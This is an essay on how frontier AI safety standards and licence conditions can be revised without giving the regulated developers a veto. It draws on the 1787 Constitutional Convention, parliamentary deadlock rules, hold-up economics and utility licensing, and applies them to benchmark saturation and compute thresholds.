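# How AI safety standards can be revised without giving the regulated developers a veto

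## What a veto over revision is and why it matters

A veto over revision is the power to stop a change to a rule by refusing to agree to it. Governments and companies are now writing safety rules for the developers of the most capable AI models. Those rules will need to change as the technology does, and somebody has to decide whether the developers can block the revisions. The developers are the regulated parties here, meaning the people, companies or public bodies that a limit binds. A similar question arose at the Philadelphia convention of 1787, where George Mason argued that constitutional amendments should not need the consent of the national legislature they might restrain. Designers of utility licences and industry standards bodies have faced versions of it since.

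### Standards, licences and licence conditions

A safety standard specifies what a developer must do, or what its model must be like, in enough detail that someone else can check. "Before release, test whether the model helps a non-expert make a biological weapon" is only part of a standard, because it doesn't specify the test or the pass mark. Companies can follow a standard voluntarily. It becomes binding when a law requires it, or when a regulator makes it a condition of a licence, which is official permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. A licence condition binds the holder for as long as the holder uses the permission.

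*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) considered two kinds of licence for "frontier AI", which it defined as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Under a deployment licence, a developer would need permission to release a model widely, and would keep that permission only while it could show that it met a set of safety standards. A development licence would also cover the earlier work of building the model, and might require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. Both were modelled on the regulation of aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Several of the 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, though the paper notes that authorship did not imply an employer's endorsement or an author's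 agreement with every claim.

They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and they warned that premature rules could become hard to change. They also wanted experts to update the requirements regularly. If a developer has to keep meeting the standards to keep its licence, then whoever can change the standards can change what the licence demands, long after the regulator granted it.

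### Why AI standards go out of date

Many AI standards rely on test scores, but tests become less useful over time. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items used to compare models, and it saturates when it can no longer tell the best models apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap (roughly, the difference that chance alone would produce). The index is about 0.02 when the gap is twice the standard error and about 0.78 when it is half the standard error. The paper counted an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the benchmarks met that threshold.

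New benchmarks did only slightly better than old ones. Of those less than 24 months old, 42.9% had saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years, and the upward trend with age was not statistically significant. Keeping the test items private made no visible difference, though only four benchmarks did so. The count of 29 is somewhat uncertain, because fewer than half the benchmarks stayed in the same band when the researchers looked at the top three models instead of the top five, though the benchmarks' ranking hardly changed. Saturation can be good news if models have really mastered a task, but it is a problem for a safety standard either way, because a test that every new model passes can't help a regulator decide which models need extra precautions.

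METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools, and the lowest answer staff could choose was "less than 50%". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of outside evidence, including its own evaluations, and it judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate.

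Lawmakers have often relied on a cruder measure, the amount of computing used to train a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

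A fixed threshold like this covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of public models above 10²⁵ FLOP at about 30 in April 2025 and projected 103 to 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. A regulator that meant to oversee a handful of frontier companies would end up overseeing many more.

The line can also miss models that it should catch. Epoch AI, in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. OpenAI had put more effort into the later stage of training, where newer methods could deliver the same performance with very roughly a tenth of the initial training. Epoch AI expected the next generation to use more computing again, so this drop may be temporary. Computing at the time of use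 is a more lasting problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model below the line can match models above it if its operator lets it compute for longer on each task, although the gains eventually level off. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the EU, US and UK approaches and found that none imposes a duty based on computing at that stage.

The rules for counting compute toward a threshold also need regular updates. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) describe a loophole in the counting rules published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. A developer can use little compute to train a model on the outputs of a "teacher" model that took much more, and leave the teacher's training out of the count. They want regulators to revisit thresholds and counting rules every three or six months.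 Bommasani and colleagues would use training compute only as an initial filter, if at all, and want policymakers to be able to replace the metric as well as the threshold number.

Some of these repairs would loosen the standard, making it less demanding, and others would tighten it, making it more demanding. Moving the EU's line from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP would loosen it by freeing some models from the extra duties. Counting the teacher model, or the computing at the time of use, would tighten it. Developers have an obvious reason to welcome loosening and resist tightening.

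### The forms a veto takes

The simplest form of veto is a consent requirement, under which a licence condition proposed by the regulator takes effect only if the developer holding the licence agrees. Under a consultation requirement, the regulator must hear the developer's objections but may then go ahead anyway.

Developers can also hold a veto inside the body that writes the rule. If a standards committee decides by unanimity, any one member can stop a revision. Most committees require less than unanimity, but developers with enough seats can still block a change by voting together. On a twelve-seat committee that needs a two-thirds majority, a revision takes eight votes, so five developers can stop it. They would have this veto even if the committee's rules didn't mention one.

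A company doesn't need a vote to block changes to a voluntary scheme, because it can leave. If it would quit rather than accept a stricter version, and the scheme is worth little without it, the organisers will probably drop the stricter version. This matters a good deal in the United States, where federal policy has relied mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders and Congress has yet to pass an AI law, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (October 2026). Some states have gone further and passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

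Required consent and a blocking vote are formal vetoes, since they rest on a legal right or a written rule. An informal veto is the ability to get the same result by other means, such as delay, lawsuits, lobbying, a threat to withdraw, or control of the information needed for a revision. METR's review of Anthropic is a small example of control over information. The terms of the pilot allowed Anthropic to veto publication of the whole review, though it didn't do so and made no redactions. METR hopes to limit such rights to redactions in future. No standard was at stake, but a regulator who wanted to tighten one would need reports of this kind.

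A veto over tightening lets a developer keep the present rule, but loosening that rule takes a separate power. A developer often has both powers over its safety framework, the document in which it publishes which capabilities it tests for and what it will do when they appear, because it wrote the document and can rewrite it. Anthropic, for instance, adopted a new version of its scaling policy in February 2026 with less emphasis on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, part of an unofficial summary of one of the company's model reports. Whether that made the policy stricter or laxer is open to argument. If a regulator needs a licence holder's consent to tighten a condition, the holder can refuse but must keep meeting the old condition, so it has less power than a company with its own framework.

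### What happens when nobody agrees

The value of a veto depends on the reversion point, meaning what applies if the two sides fail to agree. For a licence, that could be the old rule, no rule, or no licence.

Suppose strictness is measured on a scale from 0 to 10. The current rule is at 3, and the regulator wants 8. A firm licensed at strictness *s* gets a payoff of 7 − *s*, so it gets 4 under the current rule and loses 1 with each step up. Without a licence it gets 0.

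Now suppose the firm has a veto, and the rule stays at 3 if the firm and the regulator disagree. The firm would get 7 − *s* from a new rule *s*, and it already gets 4 from the current one. It therefore refuses anything stricter than 3, even if the regulator has excellent evidence for 4 or 8.

Suppose instead that the licence ends unless both sides agree on new terms. The veto is legally the same, but refusal now leaves the firm with 0, so it accepts any rule up to 7, where keeping the licence is worth no more to it than losing it. A regulator that makes the first offer can get nearly everything it wanted. But if the old rule lapses and the firm may carry on with no rule, refusal leaves it with 7, and it won't even agree to renew the rule at 3.

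| What applies if nobody agrees | Firm's payoff if it refuses | Strictest rule it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The old rule, at 3 | 4 | 3 |
| No rule, and the firm carries on | 7 | 0 |
| No licence | 0 | 7 |

In the final case, the firm has no veto. If the regulator imposes 8, the firm's payoff falls to −1, so it does better to give up the licence for a payoff of 0, and no firm operates under the rule. That may be the right outcome. If the model is too dangerous to run at anything below 8, a firm that can't bear the cost of 8 ought to stop. But a regulator that wants the firm to keep operating more safely can get no further than 7, which is also the most it could get when the firm had a veto and the licence expired without agreement.

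The effect of a veto therefore depends on what happens when nobody agrees, and the firm can still leave if the veto is removed. Leaving may also be worth more than 0. If the firm could earn 2 by moving its business to a country that requires no licence, it would leave at anything above 5, with or without a veto. A regulator that wanted more than 5 would have to make leaving less attractive, perhaps by requiring the licence for sales in its own market wherever the firm is based.

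The example assumes that everyone knows the firm's payoffs, which favors the regulator. In practice the firm knows them far better than the regulator does, and it has a strong incentive to claim that it would leave at 5 when it would really stay until 7. A regulator that believes the claim will stop at 5, and the firm will have blocked the last two steps without any legal right to do so.

### Four positions

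People who accept that AI standards must change still disagree about how much say developers should have. On the no-veto view, a developer may give evidence and object, but its refusal cannot stop a change. Defenders of required consent reply that a company that relied on its licence when it invested should not have to accept new terms without agreeing to them. Supporters of industry authorship think developers know the technology best, and would let them write and revise the standards, usually under some public oversight. On the remaining view, the regulator decides without the developer's consent, but the developer can appeal to an independent body.

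## The case that the constrained body should hold no veto

The case against a veto goes back at least to George Mason, a Virginia delegate to the convention that drafted the US Constitution in 1787. The delegates were replacing the Articles of Confederation, which nobody could amend without the agreement of Congress and every state legislature. An early proposal, the Virginia Plan, would have allowed amendments to the new constitution without the national legislature's consent. Several delegates saw no need for that, but Mason defended it.

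### Mason's argument at Philadelphia

In *George Mason Speech* (11 June 1787), Mason argued that the new plan would "certainly be defective", as the Confederation had been, so it would need amendments, and it was better to provide an orderly way of making them than to trust to "chance and violence". He thought it would be wrong to require the national legislature's consent, because the legislators might abuse their power and refuse their consent for that very reason. The fault that needed amending might be the one that had allowed the abuse.

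The convention postponed the question, and by August it had a draft under which the national legislature had to call a convention whenever two thirds of the state legislatures applied for an amendment. The delegates dropped this provision on 10 September, according to Madison's *The Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787*. Alexander Hamilton complained that the state legislatures would only seek amendments that increased their own powers, while the national legislature would be "the first to perceive" the need for others. Madison asked how an amending convention would be formed and by what rule it would decide. The delegates then adopted his alternative, under which Congress would propose amendments when two thirds of both houses wanted to or when two thirds of the states applied, and three fourths of the states would have to ratify them.

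On 15 September, two days before the signing, Mason pointed out that both routes to an amendment now depended on Congress. If the government became oppressive, as he believed it would, the people would never obtain "amendments of the proper kind". Gouverneur Morris and Elbridge Gerry moved to restore the option of a convention. According to his notes, Madison thought Congress would be just as bound to propose amendments that the states applied for as to call a convention. His only objection to adding the convention was that its form and quorum might cause difficulties. The motion passed without dissent and became part of Article V, the amendment clause.

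Opponents of the Constitution still argued that national officeholders would never give up power once they had it. Hamilton, in *The Federalist 85*, published in May 1788, expected the useful amendments to concern how the government was organised, not how much power it had. He also thought that the difficulty of governing thirteen states would force national leaders to be accommodating. His main answer, though, was that they would "have no option", because Article V's wording was "peremptory" and Congress "shall call a convention" when enough states apply. The first two answers depend on trusting Congress. Only the last could reassure someone who shared Mason's fear, and it works only if Congress obeys Article V.

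The delegates had already refused a veto to another body with something to lose, the existing Congress, which the new Constitution would abolish. The Articles required Congress to approve any change, and on 10 September Gerry and Hamilton said it was improper to proceed without that approval. James Wilson replied that it would be "worse than folly" to rely on the members from Rhode Island, and Rufus King warned that the convention could lose all its work if Congress refused. Only Connecticut voted for Hamilton's motion to require Congress's agreement to the plan.

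### Testing the premises

Mason's argument has four steps:

1. Any limit written today will turn out to be defective in some way.
2. The defect may lie in the limit on the very body whose consent is at issue.
3. That body gains from the defect.
4. Its refusal is therefore weak evidence that the change is a bad one.

He concluded that the change should not need the body's consent.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, that limits will need changing. Hamilton, who disagreed with Mason about the Constitution as a whole, quoted David Hume's remark that no human genius could design a system of laws for a large society by reason alone, and that experience would have to correct the early mistakes. The saturated benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues counted show that AI standards go wrong faster than constitutions do. But even if limits need changing, a particular change could still make things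 worse.

The second premise is only that the defect *may* lie in the limit on this body, which is enough for the argument. The body will agree to loosen a limit that is too strict, so its veto does no harm in that case, but it can use the veto to keep a limit that is too weak. A veto is useful in a case Mason didn't mention, when somebody proposes a tightening that would be a mistake.

The third premise often fails. Legislators sometimes campaign on limiting their own powers. A company may welcome a stricter safety standard if it already meets the standard and its rivals don't, or if it fears that a careless rival will cause an accident that leads to harsher rules for everyone. But bodies like these would usually consent anyway, so requiring their consent changes little. The requirement matters most when the body's interests conflict with the public's, and a designer has to plan for that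 case.

The Philadelphia convention gave slaveholding states the protection that Mason wanted to deny Congress. John Rutledge of South Carolina said he could never let the articles on slavery be changed by states "not interested in that property and prejudiced against it". To satisfy him, the delegates barred any amendment before 1808 to the clause that protected the import of slaves. Rutledge thought the other states should not decide because they had no stake in slavery, but by Mason's reasoning, having no stake made them better judges than the slaveholding states.

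A firm's refusal is weak evidence against a change if the firm would refuse good changes about as often as bad ones. Suppose a regulator proposes 100 tightenings, of which 60 are worthwhile and 40 are mistakes. Nearly all of them would cost the firm money, so it refuses 90% of the worthwhile ones and 95% of the mistakes. It therefore refuses 54 worthwhile changes and 38 mistakes, so 59% of the changes it refuses are worthwhile. Since 60% of all the proposals were worthwhile, the regulator learns almost nothing from a refusal. If the firm refused only 30% of the worthwhile changes and still refused 95% of the mistakes, its refusals would be much more informative, because only 32% of the changes it refused would be worthwhile.

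A firm's agreement is better evidence than its refusal here. The firm that refuses nearly everything still accepts 6 worthwhile changes and 2 mistakes, so 75% of what it accepts is worthwhile. A regulator can learn from a company that supports a rule against its own interest without giving that company a veto. The regulator can also learn from the company's reasons. If a developer says a new test flags harmless models, someone else can run the test to check.

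Even so, the four premises don't quite establish Mason's conclusion. In the example, the veto stops 54 worthwhile changes and 38 mistakes. The veto is a net loss if a mistake does as much harm as a worthwhile change does good. But if the harm is more than about 1.4 times the good, the veto is worth having, even though the firm's refusals are nearly uninformative. So the argument needs a fifth premise, that whoever decides instead will be right often enough.

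Hamilton attacked this missing premise when he complained that the state legislatures would also act out of self-interest. Article V partly deals with this problem by requiring three fourths of the states to ratify what a convention proposes. A few ambitious states can't change the Constitution by themselves, but the states could still act together to take power from the national government.

### Deadlock rules in Britain, Canada and Australia

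Several constitutions have replaced a veto with a suspensive veto, which is a power to delay a change for a fixed time but not to stop it. In Britain, the unelected House of Lords could once block any bill from the elected House of Commons. UK Parliament's *Parliament Act 1911* (1911) took away most of that power. Since an amendment in 1949, the procedure for an ordinary public bill has worked like this:

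1. The Commons passes the bill and sends it to the Lords at least a month before the parliamentary session ends.
2. The Lords reject the bill. Simply failing to pass it counts as rejection, and so does insisting on amendments that the Commons won't accept.
3. In the next session the Commons passes the same bill again, at least a year after its second reading (the first main debate) in the earlier session, and sends it to the Lords at least a month before the session ends.
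4. If the Lords reject it again, the Speaker of the Commons certifies that the bill has met the conditions, and it becomes law with the monarch's assent alone.

The Lords can delay a bill on taxation or spending for only a month. For other bills the delay is at least 13 months, according to the Hansard Society's *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024). Governments have used the longer procedure only seven times. That count understates the procedure's effect, because the Lords know they will eventually lose and often back down in the first session, though nobody can say how often. UK Parliament lists three more bills that governments brought back for a second session with the procedure in mind, and the Lords passed all three.

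The Lords kept a full veto over bills that would extend the life of a parliament beyond five years. Without it, a majority in the Commons could postpone the election that might remove it. So although the Lords can't block a limit on their own power, the Commons needs their consent to lift an important limit on itself. Mason's reasoning supports both rules. The procedure also excludes private bills, which apply only to particular people or organisations, and bills that start in the Lords, though a government can avoid the second exclusion by starting its bill in the Commons.

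A Labour government introduced the 1949 amendment because it worried the Lords would delay its plans to nationalise industries. The original Act had required three sessions and two years to pass a bill without the Lords' consent. The Commons used that procedure to cut the requirement to two sessions and one year, again without the Lords' consent. The House of Lords Library has described how some constitutional lawyers doubted that this was legal, and the validity of four later Acts depended on whether it was.

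The House of Lords settled the matter in *R (Jackson) v Attorney General* (2005). The UK's highest court was then a group of judges within the House of Lords, separate from the chamber that voted on bills. Supporters of fox-hunting wanted to overturn the Hunting Act 2004, which banned hunting wild mammals with dogs in most circumstances. They accepted that the Commons had followed the 1949 procedure, but argued that the 1911 Act didn't allow the Commons to use its procedure to change the procedure itself, so the 1949 Act was invalid and so was the hunting ban. They had already lost in two lower courts, and *The hunt goes on* (Parpworth, 2008) notes that this challenge failed too. The judges held that the 1911 Act's words "any Public Bill" covered a bill to amend the 1911 Act.

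*Jackson* also raised the question of whether the Commons could get around the Lords' remaining veto by using the procedure first to repeal the five-year exception and then to extend its own life. Lord Nicholls thought the exception implicitly ruled this out, while Lord Bingham thought the wording allowed it. The court didn't have to decide, but drafters can avoid the problem by stating that a protected exception also covers its own repeal.

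The Lords did consent to the original Act of 1911, but only after two general elections and a threat that the King would appoint enough new members to outvote them. Governments rarely have a threat like that available, so it is much easier to withhold a veto at the start than to take one away later. A legislature designing a new AI licence can still withhold the veto from developers.

Canada's Senate has only a suspensive veto over constitutional amendments that need provincial consent. The Constitution Act 1982 normally requires both houses of the federal parliament and some or all of the provinces to approve an amendment. Under section 47, if the Senate has not approved an amendment within 180 days of the House of Commons doing so, not counting time when Parliament is prorogued or dissolved, the Commons can approve it again and proceed without the Senate. The rule covers amendments to the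 Senate's own powers and to the way senators are chosen, so the Senate can't block its own reform if the Commons and enough provinces agree. The Commons used it in 1996 for an amendment on church-run schools in Newfoundland, after the Senate had adopted a different version. The Senate keeps a full veto over smaller constitutional changes that Parliament makes by ordinary legislation.

Australian voters decide whether to amend their constitution. Under section 128, an amendment normally passes both houses of parliament and then goes to a referendum. If one house passes it and the other refuses, the first house can pass it again after three months. If the other house refuses again, the Governor-General may put the amendment to voters anyway. It succeeds only if it wins a majority of voters nationally and in a majority of the states.

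Either house can legally use this rule against the other, but the Governor-General acts on the government's advice, so in practice the rule has favored the government. In 1914 the Senate passed several amendments that the government opposed, and the Governor-General declined to call a referendum. In 1974 the government put four amendments to the voters over the Senate's opposition, including one that would have tied Senate elections to those of the lower house. The voters rejected all four, so the government didn't get its way even though the Senate had no veto.

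| Rule | Who can delay | Length of the delay | Who can then approve the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Parliament Acts | House of Lords | At least 13 months in practice | House of Commons |
| Canada, section 47 | Senate | 180 days | House of Commons, with the provinces the amendment requires |
| Australia, section 128 | Either house | At least three months | Voters, nationally and in most states |

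Any of these delays could be too long for AI. If regulators reviewed compute thresholds as often as Casper and colleagues propose, a developer with the Lords' power to delay for 13 months could hold up a revision for at least two rounds of review.

### What Article V leaves undone

Article V of the US Constitution requires Congress to call a convention when two thirds of the states, now 34, apply for one, but it sets no deadline, and nobody can step in if Congress does nothing. Congress has never called a convention, no court has ever ordered it to, and all 27 amendments began as its own proposals. This record doesn't prove that Congress has defied the states, because on the usual count 34 of them have never had live applications on the same subject. But Article V doesn't say whether the applications must concern the same subject, how long they last or who counts them, so Congress has a good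 deal of room to find that the states have fallen short.

Madison's questions about how a convention would be formed and how it would vote are also still open. This uncertainty gives states a reason not to apply for one, which helps Congress keep control of amendments. The threat of a convention may still have some force. It may have helped push Congress to propose the Seventeenth Amendment, on the direct election of senators, though Congress has not proposed term limits for its own members.

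The Parliament Acts prevent the Lords from blocking a bill through inaction by counting inaction as rejection and letting the Commons proceed alone. If a stricter condition on an AI licence takes effect only once the developer has filed a revised safety framework, the developer can likewise delay the condition by not filing. A regulator can prevent this by setting a date on which the condition applies whether or not the developer has filed.

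### Vermeule's objection

Mason's argument resembles an old legal maxim, *nemo iudex in sua causa* (nobody should be the judge in their own cause). Adrian Vermeule, a professor at Harvard Law School, thought the maxim was at best a half-truth. In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012), he argued that impartiality is valuable, but that a constitution sometimes has to give up some of it to get expertise and independent institutions, which are valuable too.

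In several places, the US Constitution lets Congress decide matters that concern its own members. Under the signed text, reprinted in *The Writings of James Madison* (1903), each house judges the elections and qualifications of its members, and members set their own pay by law. Gerry listed that power over pay among his objections to the plan. But if another branch decided who could sit in Congress, it could keep its critics out.

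The delegates faced a similar choice on the day they restored the convention clause. Edmund Randolph wanted to stop presidents from pardoning treason, because a president might be guilty himself and the traitors might be working for him. Wilson answered that pardons for treason were necessary, that the executive was best placed to grant them, and that Congress could impeach a guilty president. Only two states voted for Randolph's motion. The delegates accepted the conflict of interest and relied on impeachment as a separate check.

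Vermeule's point about expertise is a serious one for AI, because developers know more about their own models than anyone else does. But a regulator can get that knowledge without giving developers a veto. It can require them to submit test results, let them criticise a draft standard, and publish its response to their objections. This works less well when developers withhold information, and a developer without a veto may feel it has less to gain by sharing. The regulator would then need legal powers to demand records and test models itself. It would need those powers even if developers had a veto, because a company can also withhold information to strengthen its position in negotiations.

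Giving developers a voice does less to protect independence, because a hostile government can listen to a company's objections and still write a rule to punish it. That worry is plausible, since ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration in effect limited how Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 for a time. This created a licensing scheme in practice without a law behind it. A veto would protect developers from such treatment, but also from justified tightening of the standards. Legal criteria for standards and court review address the abuse more directly.

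Vermeule's examples mostly concern public bodies, whose independence protects people outside them. Voters benefit when a president can't choose who sits in Congress. The public benefits somewhat when the government can't bully AI companies, but a company's freedom to refuse a safety standard mainly serves the company.

### ARI's version for AI

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, has applied a form of Mason's argument to frontier AI. It accepts that the companies have the deepest technical expertise and wants that expertise to inform the rules, but argues that "those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them". It says the three leading developers, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have each walked back or worked around their own safety commitments over the past two years, with no outside standard to stop them.

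ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law published in August 2026, would let developers contribute to the content of a standard but not write it, and only the regulator could set one. This goes further than Mason, who argued against giving the constrained body a veto. A company without a veto can still have a great deal of power if it writes the first draft, because it can leave out options it dislikes and the regulator may never consider them.

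The blueprint applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each one would still write its own safety framework, covering five areas of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
- automated AI research and development
- harmful manipulation
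- autonomy, including loss of control

In each area, the framework would explain how the developer tests its models, what results would trigger a response, and when the developer would notify the government. Unlike today's frameworks, it would also have to meet minimum federal standards.

The review cycle starts when developers file their frameworks, which the regulator publishes in a catalogue. The regulator then periodically updates the minimum standards, using developers' published commitments and research, technical analysis from the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and safety research by independent researchers. Government examiners check whether developers follow their frameworks and whether the frameworks are adequate, and the regulator uses their combined findings in the next update. Private verifiers could eventually help check whether developers follow their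 frameworks, but the government would always judge the frameworks' adequacy itself.

None of these contributors gets a vote. ARI wants the regulator to use its own judgment rather than average what companies already do. If one developer shows that a stronger safeguard works, the regulator can require it of everyone in the next cycle, and it can also ask for more than any company has achieved. This would help a cautious company, because its rivals would have to catch up. It might also tempt a company to keep quiet about a promising but expensive safeguard to avoid having to adopt it. Examiners who inspect the company's safety practices might find out, but they would be less likely to notice research the company had decided not to pursue.

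Congress would limit the regulator too, by writing the criteria for standards into law. The regulator could add areas of risk but couldn't summarily remove any of the original five. ARI also proposes a rule against lowering protection, a nine-year sunset and court review of emergency orders. It leaves some important matters open, including how long each review cycle should last and whether one agency or several should do the work. A long cycle would give developers some of the benefits of a suspensive veto, since an outdated standard would stay in force until the next review.

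ARI is clearer about disputes. It says that if a developer and the government disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, further development or deployment should stop until they resolve it. In the earlier licensing example, this moves the reversion point from the old rule towards no licence, so the developer loses money for as long as the dispute lasts. That removes most of the reward for stalling, but it also makes a mistaken government objection very expensive for the developer, even if the developer eventually wins.

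Developers would still have some informal power, because much of the evidence about new capabilities comes from models that only their own staff can use. To address this, ARI proposes requiring each company to report quarterly on how far it has automated its own AI research, and again within four business days of any major change. The reports would rely mainly on figures that an examiner can audit, such as the share of computing used for autonomous work. Companies would face penalties for knowingly false statements, and the law would protect employees who report violations.

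## The case for requiring the regulated party's consent

Supporters of required consent can accept Mason's reasoning and still point out that a licence limits both parties, because it sets out what the company must do and how much the state may demand. If the state can rewrite the licence alone, it controls the limits on its own power, and Mason objected to Congress having that kind of control. On this view, each side should need the other's agreement to change the licence.

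### How the fear of new terms deters investment

Economists call the underlying problem hold-up. A company can refuse bad terms before it builds a dam or a telephone network, but once it has spent the money on something it can't move or resell, it will accept much worse ones.

Suppose a plant costs 100 to build, will earn 150 over its life after running costs, and could be sold for 20 if the firm closed it. The firm expects a profit of 50, so it builds. The government then adds new licence conditions. The firm will keep running the plant as long as it has more than 20 left to earn, so the government can add costs of up to 130 before the firm closes it. If the added costs exceed 50, the firm would have been better off not building. At 130 it loses 80, the part of its outlay that it can't recover by selling the plant.

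A firm that expects this may not build. If it thinks the government will add costs of 130 with probability *p*, its expected profit is 50 − 130*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below about 38%. Even an honest government loses the plant if the firm doubts its honesty. The government can promise to leave the terms alone, but it will be tempted to break the promise once the plant is built. If new terms need the firm's consent, *p* falls to zero, so a government may do better by giving up the power to change the terms alone.

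### The English Crown's debts

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, used this reasoning to explain why lenders came to trust the English state. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but kept the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. The lenders then received no interest for several years. The Crown cut the rate to 8% in 1624 and didn't repay them until 1628.

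North and Weingast argued that a king's wish to borrow again gives him a reason to repay, but a weaker one in wartime, because a king fighting for his throne cares less about future loans. He is therefore most likely to default when he most needs to borrow. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown could not change the terms of its loans without the assent of Parliament, which represented people with wealth. Parliament also set aside particular taxes to pay the interest, and kings could no longer dismiss judges at will.

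Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 6–8% by the end of the decade and 3% in the 1730s. Heavier borrowing would normally push rates up, so North and Weingast concluded that lenders now saw much less risk of default.

Other historians doubt that 1688 made so much difference. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (Cox, 2012) reports that critics have argued that the main reforms came gradually before the revolution, and that neither interest rates nor the protection of property improved sharply after it. Cox himself credits a different set of constitutional reforms.

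Even if North and Weingast are right, their case supports something weaker than a company veto. Parliament held the power to refuse, and an individual lender couldn't stop a change that both Crown and Parliament wanted. The closest modern equivalent would be a rule requiring the legislature to approve changes to a licence. A loan also mainly affects the lenders and the taxpayers who repay it, whereas an AI licence affects many people exposed to the model's risks who have no say in the terms.

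### Telephone licences in five countries

Telephone regulation is a closer parallel to an AI licence. *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) compared it in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. Most of a telephone network's cost goes into cables that nobody can move, and voters like cheap calls. A government is therefore tempted to hold prices down once a company has laid the cables.

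The best evidence for requiring consent comes from Jamaica. In the 1960s its government gave a new commission wide discretion over telephone prices. Investment suffered, and the state took over the company in the 1970s. When the government sold it again in the late 1980s, it granted a 25-year licence that promised a return of 17.5% to 20% on shareholders' equity. The company could enforce the licence in court as a contract, and investment recovered.

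Chile instead got a similar result by writing detailed pricing rules into a statute, which a president couldn't change without Congress. Argentina and the Philippines had weaker restraints on their presidents, and in the Philippines the telephone company's investment rose and fell with its owners' political connections.

Levy and Spiller concluded that many regulatory procedures can work well, as long as something restrains arbitrary action by officials. A licence that the government can't alter alone is one such restraint. It is especially useful in a country like Jamaica, where the courts will enforce a contract, but one party usually controls both the government and the legislature and could easily change a statute.

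Britain's experience suggests that companies will also invest when they expect their terms to tighten. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector*, found that investment jumped even though Britain had no constitutional protection against regulators' discretion. They credited the courts' tradition of upholding contracts, along with several weaker safeguards. The regulator gradually tightened its price limits, which they attributed largely to growing competition and to better cost and demand conditions for British Telecom.

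Five countries are too few to isolate the effect of consent. Governments that offered binding licences may have been friendlier to investors in other ways, and a promised return of at least 17.5% would attract money even without a veto. Still, the comparison counts against the claim that companies invest only when they hold a veto, since Chile attracted investment under a statute. It also covers only investment and service, and a licence could do well on both while leaving the public exposed to a serious hazard.

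### Protecting a party that others can outvote

A second argument for consent is that it can protect a party from changes imposed by a large majority. Article V of the US Constitution says that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. On 15 September 1787, the day Mason complained about Congress's control of amendments, Roger Sherman of Connecticut raised the opposite worry, that three fourths of the states might abolish a particular state or take away its equality in the Senate.

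Sherman first asked for a broader guarantee that also covered each state's internal affairs. Madison replied that every state would then want its own exception, and the motion failed. Gouverneur Morris then proposed protecting only the Senate vote. The delegates agreed without debate, which Madison attributed in his notes to the "circulating murmurs of the small States".

If Article V didn't require a state's consent before taking away its equal vote in the Senate, 38 states could now ratify an amendment that removed the other 12 from the Senate. That vote deserves special protection because a state that loses it also loses a means of defending everything else. The veto is also narrow, since a state can't use it to stop an amendment on another subject.

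Even this narrow veto has a drawback. Wyoming has fewer than 600,000 people and California about 39 million, yet each has two senators. Anyone who thinks this is a defect in the Constitution would need the consent of Wyoming and every other small state to fix it. If those states refused, they would be doing so to keep an advantage, as Mason predicted Congress would.

Article 108 of the UN Charter gives the strongest members a much broader veto. An amendment needs the votes of two thirds of the General Assembly and ratification by two thirds of all members, which must include China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Any one of those five can block an amendment that the other 192 members have ratified, including an amendment to remove the veto.

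The great powers insisted on vetoes as a condition of joining the United Nations, which would have been weak without those countries. They have sometimes accepted changes they disliked. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from 11 members to 15, with France and the Soviet Union voting against and Britain and the United States abstaining. All five permanent members had ratified the change by 1965, but it left their vetoes intact.

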